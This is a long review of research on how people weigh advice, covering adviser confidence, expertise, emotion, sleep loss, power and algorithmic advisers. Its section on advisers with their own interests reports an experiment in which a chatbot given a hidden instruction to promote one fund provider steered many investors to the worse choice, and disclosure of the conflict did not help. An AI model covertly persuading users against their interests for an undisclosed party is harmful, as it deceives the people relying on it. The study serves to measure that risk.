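Consulting experts can shield the director from blame only if other people know about the decision. In a Zurich experiment, first players delegated about three times as often when someone could punish them, so one useful comparison is between the director's public decisions and equally difficult ones that nobody will hear about. If she calls in experts only for the public ones, and especially for unpopular decisions she has no real doubt about, accuracy is probably not her main reason. She is also likely to name the expert more prominently when she announces the closure than when she announces good results.

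The way the director asks also matters. An expert is most useful if he reaches his own view, but *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025) notes that people sometimes share their preliminary conclusions when they ask for advice, which undermines the adviser's independence. If she asks the expert to confirm that the factory must close, she learns less than if she gives him the accounts and asks what he would do. But people also share their conclusions when they aren't seeking cover, so doing this is better evidence of a poor consultation than of a dishonest one.

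Her response to disagreement is more revealing. An objection should lead her to investigate it if she wants to be right, and to ask other experts until one agrees if she wants cover. An observer can't tell which she wants from the number of experts she asks, because Hütter and Ache's students also asked for more advice after disagreement. The observer would need to know when she stopped asking and whether she told her board about the unwelcome opinions or only the last one.

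People who sincerely want the right answer still ignore much of the advice they get, as the students did with their calorie estimates. So a director who has never changed her mind after hearing from experts may still want the right answer and just be discounting their advice.

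## Judging the adviser: confidence, expertise and track record

A director who asks an expert whether to close a factory usually can't check his answer. She can only judge it by cues that tend to go with good answers, such as how confident he sounds, his qualifications and how his earlier advice turned out. Each of these cues is a rough guide to his accuracy, but how much weight she should give his advice also depends on how closely his errors resemble hers.

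### Confidence as evidence

In several studies, including Sniezek and Van Swol (2001), judges gave more weight to more confident advisers. Price and Stone (2004) called the underlying rule of thumb the *confidence heuristic*: people often assume that someone who shows more confidence knows more. The rule is reasonable as long as people are more confident when they are right, and they usually are, though the link can be weak.

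An adviser's confidence can be informative in two ways. Suppose three advisers each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Anna says she is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% sure of the other 50, of which 15 are right. Boris says he is 60% sure of every answer. Both have good *calibration*, because their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Only Anna has *metacognitive sensitivity*, because her confidence helps distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones. Clara gets the same questions right as Anna but says 100% where Anna says 90%, and 90% where Anna says 30%. She is badly calibrated, but her confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as well as Anna's does.

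A judge who would get half of each kind of question right alone can get 70 right with Anna's help, by following her when she is 90% sure and ignoring her otherwise. With Boris, the judge's best strategy is to follow him every time, which gets 60 right. With Clara, the judge can get 70 right after learning how often she is right when she says she is 90% sure, but only 60 by taking her stated confidence at face value.

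Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, a paper on advice that comes with a range of likely values, summarise earlier research in which people favoured advisers who gave more precise estimates. People also preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily find out who had been right. Some advisers seem to know this and overstate their confidence on purpose.

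### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Whether admitting doubt costs an adviser influence depends on how she expresses it, according to *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018). In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was more likely than another. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* adds that most participants who chose between advisers leaned towards the one who included the uncertainty. However, participants disliked the word "probably" when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

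An adviser can say "There is a 60% chance" with complete assurance because it describes the event, whereas "I'm not sure" describes the adviser, and a listener may take it to mean that someone else would know.

Ratings don't show whether people act on advice, so Gaertig and Simmons ran 12 more studies with 17,615 participants. In most of them, people forecast the results of upcoming American basketball, baseball or football games, such as the total points in a football game, and then saw an adviser's forecast. Some saw only a best guess of, say, 45 points. Others were also told there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants then usually chose whether to submit their own forecast or the adviser's for a bonus. In all but one of the studies, those who saw the range followed the advice more, although in some the difference was small enough to be chance. The width of the range,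 the quality of the advice and information about the adviser's past performance made no difference.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons. People who know that the future is uncertain may not believe an adviser who claims to know it exactly. A range also lets people check their own forecasts: someone who has predicted 70 points can see that her number is outside the likely range, which she couldn't tell from a best guess of 45 alone.

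The ranges came from past results, betting odds or published models, so they were honest. An adviser who wants to be hired can give a narrower range than the evidence justifies, and the studies do not show whether people would notice.

### Expertise: labels and better information

Judges give more weight to advisers who are labelled as experts. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, the weight rose from 32% to 48%. Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025), in *Seeing Things Differently*, note that an adviser can look like an expert because of accurate answers on earlier tasks or because of a status that leads people to presume ability. Status is quicker to check than a record, but it describes the adviser's average ability over a whole field, while the judge wants to know whether he is likely to be right about her question.

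Kumar and colleagues studied a kind of expertise that judges can see for themselves. Participants estimated how many objects were in a pictured jar, seen from the side, from above or from one of three angles in between. Upright cylinders are easiest to count from above, where their ends show, while a pile of flat disks is easiest to count from the side. When 200 people had to say which of two views would give a better estimate, their choices matched the views from which others had made smaller errors.

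In the main experiment, 275 participants made an estimate, then saw an adviser's estimate and an empty jar from the adviser's angle. They gave the advice more weight when the adviser had the better view. The comparison between the two views predicted the weight better than either view alone, so participants weren't simply following others whenever their own view was poor. This held whether the advice was labelled as coming from a person or an AI.

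Participants still gave the advice too little weight. Kumar and colleagues measured this against the weight that would have brought each final estimate closest to the true number, a weight nobody could have known at the time. If anything, this standard understates how much people underweight good advisers. If an adviser's errors are half as large as the judge's and unrelated to them, the weight that is best in hindsight averages about 0.66, while the best constant weight is 0.8.

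### Track record

A judge who consults the same adviser repeatedly can rely on experience instead of the adviser's label. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that judges form an opinion of an adviser quickly and revise it asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

It can be reasonable for a judge to lose more trust after a wrong answer than he gains after a right one, even though this looks like a bias. Suppose that good advisers are right 95% of the time and poor ones 60%, and that a judge thinks a new adviser is equally likely to be either. One right answer should raise the probability that the adviser is good from 50% to only 61%, because poor advisers are often right too. One wrong answer should lower it to 11%, and the adviser would then need five right answers in a row to get back above 50%. On harder questions, where good advisers are right 60% of the time and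 poor ones 30%, a right answer should raise the probability to 67% and a wrong one should lower it to 36%, so the asymmetry disappears. A judge who drops an adviser after one mistake may therefore be right to do so if the question was easy, but a mistake on a hard question is only weak evidence that the adviser is poor.

### Seven advisers and an ideal judge

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of how people combine all of these cues. It reports two experiments in Milan, with 46 and 43 participants.

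Participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second. Some of the dots moved in the same direction and the rest appeared at random. Each participant drew a line to show the common direction and estimated the probability that it was within 10 degrees of the correct answer, which a random guess would be 11% of the time. They then saw the line and stated confidence of an adviser identified as artificial, next to their own. They drew a final line and saw the correct answer. Each participant did this 54 times with each of seven advisers.

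The software built the advisers from each participant's own earlier performance, so that six of the seven differed from the participant in one known respect. One was 20 percentage points more accurate, and another was 20 points less accurate. Two others matched the participant's accuracy, but one was 20 points more confident on average and the other 20 points less. Two more matched both averages but differed in metacognitive sensitivity. One adviser's confidence had a correlation of about 0.7 with whether it was right, while the other's was uncorrelated with whether it was right. The seventh adviser matched the participant in all three respects.

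Zonca and colleagues also built an ideal judge, a statistical model given the same information as the participant on each trial. It started with no information about the participant or the adviser. On each trial, it calculated the most probable direction from both lines, both confidence ratings and its estimates from earlier trials. It was then given the correct answer and updated its estimates of how accurate, how confident and how sensitive the participant and the adviser were. The difference in accuracy between its final answers and the participant's shows how much the participant lost by using the advice badly.

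Advice raised average accuracy in the first experiment from 42% to 51%, and even the worst adviser did not lower it. But participants gave advice an average weight of 0.36, although the advisers as a group were as accurate as the participants and their advice therefore warranted a weight of 0.5. The table shows how many percentage points participants' final accuracy fell below the ideal judge's. A dash marks a difference that was not statistically clear.

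| How the adviser differed from the participant | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 12 | 10 |
| Confidence a strong guide to accuracy | 8 | 6 |
| No difference | 4 | 4 |
| Less confident | 4 | – |
| More confident | – | – |
| Less accurate | – | – |
| Confidence no guide to accuracy | – | – |

Participants fell furthest short of the ideal judge when they had the best advisers. Advice from the more accurate adviser raised their accuracy by 16 points, but they still ended 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better to copy it every time. The ideal judge ended about 6 points above the adviser because it combined the advice with what the participant had seen.

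Participants gave too much weight to advisers' average confidence. According to the regression estimates, an adviser 20 points more confident than the participant gained about 0.06 in weight, as did one 20 points more accurate. The ideal judge would have given the more accurate adviser about 0.17 more weight. Participants in the first experiment were themselves overconfident, averaging 69% confidence and 46% accuracy. The more confident adviser was therefore typically almost 90% sure but right less than half the time, while the less confident one was close to perfectly calibrated. Although participants had seen the correct answer after every trial, they corrected for an adviser's habit of overstating its confidence by only about two fifths of the right amount.

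Participants made the opposite mistake with confidence on individual trials, which they used too little. They responded to changes in their own confidence almost as the ideal judge did, but far too weakly to changes in the adviser's. They often failed to follow an adviser with high sensitivity when it was unusually sure, which was when they should have followed it.

One explanation is that participants hadn't worked out what the advisers were like. After each block, they could tell which advisers were more or less accurate than they were. But they couldn't tell the adviser whose confidence was informative from the one whose confidence wasn't, and they judged the first to be more accurate than themselves when it was only equally accurate.

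To test this explanation, the second experiment showed participants their own and their adviser's accuracy, average confidence and sensitivity before each block. A graph also showed how confident each had been when right and when wrong. Participants could now tell all the advisers apart. They became somewhat less overconfident and made slightly better use of an adviser that was surer than they were. But the average weight they gave advice was 0.35, and overall their use of advice was no closer to the ideal.

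Zonca and colleagues conclude that people who know how good an adviser is in general have trouble deciding how much weight to give a particular answer. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) compares this to admitting that an expert knows more on average but adding, a little too often, "but not in this particular case".

The third of participants who used advice best gained 13 points on average, and 7 even from the less accurate adviser. The third who used it worst gained 2 points or less from most advisers and lost 4 with the less accurate one. People whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy also used advice worse, even after Zonca and colleagues allowed for their lower accuracy, so the people who most need advice seem to get the least from it.

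The ideal judge calculates without effort, but a person who has to make a judgment and move on may reasonably settle for a rougher method. The task also gave immediate feedback hundreds of times, which few real consultations do. The director with the factory may wait years to learn whether her expert was right, if she ever does, so her opinion of him will probably be less well informed than the Milan participants' opinions of their advisers.

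### Advisers with interests of their own

The Milan advisers had nothing to gain from the participants' answers, but financial advisers often have something to gain from their clients' decisions. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested what happens when the adviser is a chatbot working for one side.

Participants in the online experiment set up a savings plan with real money at stake. They first decided how much of 100 units to invest in an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. The first charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the second charged 6 units and 3%. The first is better for someone who invests 40 units, since 38 × 0.91 is 34.6 and 34 × 0.97 is 33.0. The second is better for someone who invests 100, by 91.2 to 89.2. Because the market affects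 both funds equally, the better provider for a given amount is the same whatever the market does.

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider. Others first chatted with an adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had a hidden instruction to promote one provider, picked at random. Of these investors, 87% chose correctly when it promoted the better provider and 34% when it promoted the worse one. If such a chatbot promotes each provider equally often, about 61% of investors choose correctly, slightly fewer than with no adviser.

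Another group of investors was told that the chatbot came from "their bank", which was played by another participant. The investors knew that this person's bonus depended on which provider they chose. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make investors more sceptical, but it made no detectable difference. Of these investors, 90% chose correctly when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 35% when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers who earned a commission also steered investors, though less strongly.

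The disclosure was incomplete, which may be why it failed. Investors knew that the bank had an interest but not which provider it favoured, so they could only give the advice less weight or check the sums, not adjust in the opposite direction. In Jaquiery's experiments, people did give less weight to advisers who might mislead them, but those advisers gave only a date. The chatbot gave reasons and answered questions, and a good argument may have made its motives seem less important. Greubel and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which an explicit notice of sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect of chatbots that promoted sponsored products.

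Being good at the task gave people little protection against bad advice. Among investors who put in enough money to make the second provider the better choice, 88% chose it without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the other provider. Some of the 88% may have chosen correctly for a weak reason, such as the lower percentage fee, and would have been unable to answer a detailed argument.

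Advisers with a conflict of interest may believe their own advice. Linnainmaa and colleagues (2021), cited by Greubel and colleagues, found that some human financial advisers put their own money into the costly products they recommend. Such an adviser can be sincere, confident and wrong, and a client who looks for signs of dishonesty will find none.

### How sure a language model sounds

A language model's apparent confidence is even harder to interpret, as the same chatbot shows. When Greubel and colleagues asked the model neutrally which provider was better for each of 1,000 randomly drawn amounts, it was right 99% of the time. When instructed to promote the worse provider, it argued well enough to cut investors' correct choices by almost 30 points. Investors saw only the argument, so they couldn't tell what the model would have answered to a neutral question.

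Without any such instruction, a model's stated confidence may resemble Anna's, Boris's or Clara's. In 2025, Griot and colleagues concluded that large language models lacked the metacognition that reliable medical reasoning requires. Zonca and colleagues cite that work as a reason to expect AI systems' confidence signals to vary widely in quality. Because Griot and colleagues studied medical reasoning in models that have since been replaced, their conclusion is more a reason to check current systems than a judgment of them.

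A model that sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong resembles the Milan adviser with uninformative confidence. Participants did about as well with that adviser as anyone could have, but there was little to gain. If the model also sounds surer than its accuracy warrants, its confidence will probably lead people to give its advice too much weight, even after they have seen it make mistakes. A model whose confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones would be much more useful. The Milan adviser with that ability raised accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and could have raised it by 19, which suggests that users would get much of the benefit but not all of it.

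People don't seem to mind numerical uncertainty in a machine's advice. In 10 of Gaertig and Simmons's 12 studies on ranges, the adviser was a statistical model. But those ranges were based on past data. A percentage in a chatbot's answer is as trustworthy as those ranges only if someone has compared the chatbot's earlier percentages with what happened.

A regular user can begin to compare a system's stated confidence with its accuracy. If 18 of the 20 answers that a system called 90% certain turn out right, the 90% figure is probably not greatly exaggerated, since a system that was right 70% of the time would get at least 18 right only about 4% of the time. A landlord could keep such a tally for predictions about which tenants will pay by the end of the month, but not for advice on how lenient to be.

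## How emotion, stress, time pressure and power change the use of advice

The landlord may treat the same note from her adviser about the late tenants differently depending on whether she reads it on a quiet morning, after a night without sleep, or ten minutes after one of them has shouted at her.

Emotion, stress, time pressure and power can change a decision-maker's *receptiveness*, her *discernment*, or both. Receptiveness is how far she moves towards advice on average, and discernment is how much further she moves towards good advice than towards bad. Suppose she normally gives a good adviser a weight of 0.50 and a poor one 0.20. If a bad night's sleep raises these to 0.60 and 0.30, she has become more receptive and her discernment is unchanged. If it changes them to 0.40 and 0.30, her average weight is still 0.35, but the gap between the two advisers has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.10. A researcher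 who tested her only with the good adviser would report that lack of sleep made her less open to advice, and one who tested her only with the poor adviser would report the opposite.

In laboratory studies, people tend to give advice too little weight, so more receptive judges usually do better, but they do worse if the advice is bad enough. Judges who are less able to tell good advice from bad are less accurate whenever their advisers differ in quality.

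### Gratitude and anger

Gino and Schweitzer (2008), in *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, studied incidental emotions, which are caused by something unrelated to the decision. They asked 109 students at Carnegie Mellon to guess the weights of three people from photographs. Each student then watched a film clip of less than four minutes and spent about five minutes writing. One group saw a man suffer unfair treatment, another saw a man receive an unexpected favour from his coworkers, and both groups wrote about how they would feel in the man's place. A neutral group watched fish on the Great Barrier Reef and wrote about their daily activities.

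The students then saw the photographs again, with estimates that supposedly came from another participant. Gino and Schweitzer had made these estimates by raising or lowering each true weight by 2 to 10 pounds. In a second experiment, with 107 people, they also asked how much participants trusted this stranger, for example to repay a $40 loan.

| Mood | Weight of advice, first experiment | Weight of advice, second experiment | Final error in pounds, first | Final error in pounds, second |
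|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.18 | 19.4 | 20.8 |
| Neutral | 0.27 | 0.26 | 17.3 | 18.7 |
| Gratitude | 0.55 | 0.52 | 13.6 | 15.5 |

Trust seems to explain much of why grateful people give advice more weight than angry people do. On a scale from 1 to 7, grateful participants rated their trust in the stranger advising them at 4.7, neutral participants at 2.8 and angry participants at 2.4. When Gino and Schweitzer controlled for these ratings, the gap between grateful and angry participants in the weight given to advice shrank from 0.34 to 0.12.

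Gratitude improved accuracy because the advice was excellent. In the first experiment, students in a neutral mood were off by about 22 pounds before they saw the advice, which was never off by more than 10. Gino and Schweitzer acknowledge that gratitude could do harm if the advice were bad. Everyone received the same good advice, so the experiments measure how receptive people were to advice and can't show whether mood affects their ability to tell good advice from bad.

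The evidence on anger and accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In both experiments, angry participants' final estimates were about two pounds less accurate than neutral participants', a gap that could easily be chance in samples of this size. In the first experiment, advice improved the two groups' estimates by almost the same amount.

The effect of gratitude is surprisingly large. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, suggesting that an adviser was good raised the weight of advice from 0.37 to 0.48. A short film about someone else's coworkers, used to make participants grateful, apparently raised it by more than twice that amount. The film also raised trust in a stranger by 2.5 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. Participants may have guessed what the experimenters wanted, although the instructions presented the film and the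 estimates as two unrelated studies.

Re-examining the data would help, but that may not be possible. In June 2023, Harvard placed Francesca Gino on leave and requested the retraction of four articles she had co-authored, over concerns about data tampering. She denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Some of her co-authors then set up Many Co-Authors, a website about the origin and availability of the data behind all her joint articles. In his entry for the 2008 paper, Maurice Schweitzer states that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments, that he never had the raw data, and that he doesn't have what someone would need to reproduce the results. The site publishes such answers without checking them. An entry isn't an accusation, because the site covers every article she co-authored. Since the data may be unavailable, confidence in the result has to come from new experiments.

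*Emotions in advice taking* (De Hooge and colleagues, 2014) reports five experiments on emotions such as gratitude, pride, anger and shame. De Hooge and colleagues argue that an emotion's effect on the use of advice depends both on whether it is pleasant and on whether it concerns oneself or someone else. Gratitude and pride are both pleasant, but gratitude should increase the use of advice because it improves one's opinion of other people, while pride should reduce it because it improves one's opinion of oneself. By the same reasoning, anger at others should reduce the use of advice and shame should increase it. In the experiments, the two dimensions did interact.

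This account can also explain why pride and guilt did not change how much people trusted others in Schweitzer's earlier work with Jennifer Dunn, which Gino and Schweitzer cite. The weight a judge gives to advice depends on how she rates the adviser relative to herself, so pride can lower that weight without changing how much she trusts anyone.

### Anxiety

Anxiety is unpleasant, like anger, but it seems to have the opposite effect. Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012), in *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*, report eight experiments in which anxious people sought more advice and relied on it more than people in a neutral mood. Other unpleasant emotions did not have this effect. They suggest that anxiety lowers self-confidence, which fits Wang and Du's finding that blurred photographs made students less confident and more willing to use advice.

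In these experiments, anxious people also thought advice was better in general and were worse at noticing when it was poor or came from someone with a conflict of interest, according to *Jumpy and jonesing for guidance* (2012), a summary of the paper on the blog Psych Your Mind. Their loss of confidence may explain this. One way to spot bad advice is to notice that it is far from one's own estimate, and a judge who doubts her estimate loses that check.

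If so, anxiety is more dangerous than its effect on the average weight people give advice suggests. A little anxiety may help someone who discounts advice too heavily, provided her adviser is honest and competent. But an adviser who earns a commission would also prefer her to be anxious, and she would be less likely to notice his conflict of interest. Gino is a co-author, so independent confirmation is desirable here as well.

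### A night without sleep

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that can separate receptiveness from discernment. Forty-six students stayed awake for 24 hours without caffeine, supervised by research assistants, while another 50 slept at home for an average of six and a half hours. Both groups then estimated 30 airline distances between European cities and revised their estimates after seeing advice.

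The students knew that one of their two advisers had supposedly ranked 52nd out of 100 earlier participants and the other 7th. The lower-ranked adviser's estimates were off by 55% on average and the higher-ranked adviser's by 16%. The students' own first estimates were off by 46% if they had slept and 52% if they hadn't, a difference that may be due to chance.

The table compares the weights they gave the advice with a rough calculation of the weights it deserved. The calculation assumes all errors are unbiased and independent, and uses the average errors to measure their spread.

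| Adviser | Weight given, rested | Weight given, no sleep | Weight deserved, rested | Weight deserved, no sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 52nd | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Ranked 7th | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The sleepless students gave more weight to both advisers, though the increase for the better one could be chance. They also distinguished slightly less between the two, with a gap in weights of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the rested students. But every weight in the table is too low, so the increases brought the sleepless students closer to the right weights.

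With the better adviser, the tired students reduced their error by 27 percentage points and the rested students by 20, after which the two groups were equally accurate. Häusser and colleagues suggest that tired people may know their judgment is impaired and rely on advice to compensate.

The result for the weaker adviser is less certain because of how Häusser and colleagues calculated weights. They used the absolute size of each change, which counts a move away from the advice as a move towards it. If a student first says 500 km, sees advice of 700 km and then enters 450 km, the weight should be −0.25, but this method records it as 0.25. Tired students are probably more likely to forget their first answer or mistype the second, and either mistake would look like taking advice. Their gain in accuracy with the better adviser suggests that they did follow that advice. With the weaker adviser,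 they gave the advice more weight than rested students did but improved no more, and careless typing would produce the same pattern.

The students could tell from the advisers' ranks which one was better, but a manager after a sleepless night usually has to judge that for herself. Häusser and colleagues leave open whether lack of sleep makes people worse at judging advisers.

### Hurry and acute stress

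Time pressure could either increase or decrease a judge's use of advice. She has less time to work out her own estimate, so she should be less sure of it and more willing to accept advice. But she also has less time to think about the advice, which makes it easier to keep the answer she already has.

Telling participants to answer quickly did not change how much they discounted advice in Trouche and colleagues' experiment, but it barely sped up their answers. Shaw and Nave have since tested time pressure with an AI adviser.

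The average weight judges give to advice may be a poor measure of how time pressure affects them. If Himmelstein and Budescu are right that compromise takes the most effort, a hurried judge will compromise less often and more often keep her own estimate or copy the adviser's. Her average weight might not change, but she would lose the accuracy that comes from blending the two estimates.

Acute stress, such as that caused by a threat or a public emergency, combines time pressure with anxiety and strong bodily arousal. The anxiety experiments suggest that a stressed judge would be more receptive to advice and less discerning about it. Häusser and colleagues' results with sleep-deprived students point in the same direction, but those students spent the night watching films, reading and listening to music, and had no time limit on their estimates. Tiredness is different from alarm, so similar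 results wouldn't show that the two work in the same way.

### Power

People in charge tend to use less advice. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) began with 208 professionals who were about to start business school. They rated their own power at work, such as their authority over hiring and pay, and their confidence in their own judgment. Coworkers, an average of four per professional, then rated how open that person was to colleagues' opinions.

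People with more power were rated slightly lower for taking advice, and their greater confidence seemed to account for this. Each additional point on the six-point power scale went with a rating only 0.05 points lower on the six-point advice scale. Before See and colleagues adjusted for gender, length of acquaintance and how good a leader the person seemed, the correlation was −0.09, which could be due to chance. They used ratings only from peers and team members, not from subordinates, whose advice a boss might find easiest to ignore.

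In their second study, 63 students guessed the tuition fees of seven American universities and then saw a fellow student's answers, which were the correct fees rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. Students who thought of themselves as powerful, and agreed with statements such as "I can get others to do what I want", gave this advice less weight. A student who scored two points higher on the seven-point scale gave it about 0.12 less weight, against an average of 0.45. Confidence again explained much of the difference, even though the first guesses of students who felt powerful were no more accurate than anyone else's.

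Neither study shows that power is the cause, so See and colleagues ran two experiments that manipulated it. Participants with more power again took less advice, and in the last experiment their final answers were less accurate.

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, also manipulated power. Participants wrote four or five sentences about a time they had power over someone, or someone had power over them, then revised estimates of people's weights or of the money in a jar. The table shows how often they ignored the advice completely.

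| Experiment and adviser | Wrote about having power | Wrote about someone else's power over them |
|---|---|---|
| First (107 people): another participant | 66% | 26% |
| Second (132 people): no practice | 68% | 23% |
| Second: ten practice rounds with feedback | 76% | 9% |
| Third (199 people): average earlier performer | 53% | 31% |
| Third: top 5% of earlier performers | 56% | 7% |

People who had written about being in someone's power paid attention to the adviser's quality. People who had written about having power ignored good and poor advisers about equally often, so they were both less receptive and less discerning. They may have been less discerning partly because they were less receptive. In the second experiment, they gave advice an average weight of 0.14, which left little room to give a poor adviser less.

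Tost and colleagues propose that a powerful person sees an expert as a rival. In their third experiment, they asked participants how much they would enjoy competing and how important it was to keep score. With a top-ranked adviser, powerful participants scored 5.7 out of 7 for competitiveness and powerless ones 4.3. With an average adviser, the scores were 5.0 and 4.8. Competitiveness was associated with greater confidence, which was associated with less use of advice.

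Participants answered these questions after they had finished revising their estimates, which weakens this explanation. Someone who has just ignored an expert may say she is confident in order to justify it. The writing task also lowered people's sense of power more than it raised it. Participants who wrote about having power rated the power they had felt at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 2.7 for those who wrote about being in someone's power and 4.7 for a control group who wrote about their last trip to the supermarket. If felt power drives the result, the control group should behave much like the high-power group. But in the first experiment the control group ignored the advice 34% of the time, which was much closer to the rate in the low-power group.

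Still, See and colleagues, who worked without Gino, also found that power lowers the use of advice by raising confidence. The two papers differ on whether rivalry contributes too.

If rivalry does matter, encouraging powerful people to cooperate with their advisers might help. In the fourth experiment by Tost and colleagues, powerful participants who were led to feel that they were cooperating with their advisers once again gave experts more weight than novices. See and colleagues note that powerful people may also refuse advice because they think their role requires them to look sure of themselves. In the first study, though, the people coworkers rated as good leaders were mostly the ones they rated as open to advice. Raters who like someone tend to score that person highly on everything, so this isn't strong evidence that listening makes someone a better leader.

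### Personality

Some people may be harder to advise whatever state they are in. In *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others*, Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich (2017) measured two broad traits in 793 students across three studies. *Agency* includes qualities such as independence and self-reliance, and *communion* includes qualities such as loyalty and politeness. The students estimated distances between capitals, and in two of the studies also people's body weights, with advice from someone of average ability.

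More agentic students gave advice less weight, but the correlation across all three studies was only −0.11. A student one standard deviation above average in agency would give advice about 0.01 less weight. This was partly because agentic students rated their own ability more highly, and they were slightly more accurate. Communion had no reliable effect.

Schultze and colleagues note that people who rise to powerful positions may also be more competent than others, which would justify some of their resistance to advice. Experiments that assign power at random can't detect this. In a 2015 study by Kausel and colleagues, narcissistic people also used less advice, because they thought less of the adviser's expertise, but they were no more accurate than others.

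The three studies also show how easily such research can mislead. In the first, 86 of the 191 students had taken part in advice experiments before. When Schultze and colleagues left them out, communion appeared to increase the use of advice, as they had predicted, with a correlation of 0.22. The effect disappeared when they repeated the study with 251 people new to such experiments. In the third study, they asked students to rate their own ability before seeing any advice, so that students could not use the rating to justify how they had used the advice. The indirect effect of agency through self-rated ability fell to about a quarter of its earlier size. Tost and colleagues' measures of confidence and competitiveness could also reflect such justification.

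The second study raised a further doubt about estimating weight from photographs, the task Gino and Schweitzer also used. Students followed the advice less when it implied that the person was heavier than they had said, and this difference was larger among more communal students. The students may have been reluctant to call anyone fat. A film that makes people angry or grateful could change how polite they are as well as how trusting.

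### From a film clip to a crisis

Gino and Schweitzer regard their experiments as a cautious test, because emotions caused by the decision itself should be stronger than those left over from watching a film. That is plausible, but such emotions can also carry information about the adviser. Someone who is angry with an adviser because he misled her last year has a good reason to give his advice less weight, whereas anger about a film scene has nothing to do with him. Emotion may therefore have a larger effect in real decisions than in the laboratory and still be less of a mistake.

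A crisis also brings several of these states at once. Häusser and colleagues had in mind the overnight European summits on financial rescue packages for Greece. A minister at four in the morning is tired and probably anxious, which should make her use more advice. She is also powerful and may be furious with the other side, which should make her use less. These experiments changed one state at a time, so they can't show which effect would be stronger. The stakes were also small. Gino and Schweitzer's second group received a flat $7 however well they did, and Tost and colleagues paid a dollar for each sufficiently accurate estimate.

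Real advisers also differ from those in the laboratory. Häusser and colleagues expect tired people to give way even more to an adviser who is in the room and tells them what to do than to a number on a screen. The minister's officials have been up all night too, whereas the sleep-deprived participants in the laboratory recovered their accuracy by following an adviser whose estimates were as good as they had been the day before.

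## Advice from algorithms and AI compared with advice from people

Psychologists were debating whether people would take advice from computer programs long before anyone could chat with one. *Algorithm aversion* means giving a machine's advice less weight than the same advice from a person, and *algorithm appreciation* means giving it more. The two papers that introduced these terms, four years apart, seem to contradict each other.

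### People who saw an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as admissions officers for a business school. Participants saw facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast each one's later success as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts. Before the forecasts that counted, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answers, some watched the model make 15, some did both and some did neither.

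Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for all ten applicants. They would earn a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the applicant's actual percentile. On average, the model would have earned them $1.78 and their own forecasts $1.38. Even so, participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Three more studies, with 1,800 people in total, produced the same result. Across all the studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of practice forecasts had seen the model do better.

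Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver who picks a slow route may forgive herself but stop trusting a navigation device that picks the same route. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. People's confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.5 and 2.7, whatever they had seen.

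Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the model wasn't very good. The instructions described it as a sophisticated model built by "thoughtful analysts", but it missed by 23 percentiles on average. Someone who guessed 50 for every applicant would have missed by about 25. The model came within 5 percentiles less than a fifth of the time, so a participant who watched 15 forecasts typically saw two or three that close. But participants who concluded that their own forecasts were more accurate were mistaken, since those missed by 27 on average.

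A mediocre model can't be the whole explanation, though. In two of the later studies, participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers and made errors almost twice as large as the model's, yet seeing the model's forecasts still made them less likely to choose it. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

### The same number with a different label

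*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used the judge-advisor procedure. In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph and then saw advice of 163 pounds, the average of 415 earlier estimates. The man weighed 164 pounds. Some participants read that the advice was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm.

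Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The next two experiments tested topics where a machine might seem out of place. When participants forecast songs' positions in the American charts, the weights were 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for people. When they predicted how much one stranger would like another on a date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26.

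Logg and colleagues then described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, most of them from the mailing list of a decision-making research society, and offered a prize for accurate predictions of its results. The researchers expected participants to give people's advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given it 0.12 less.

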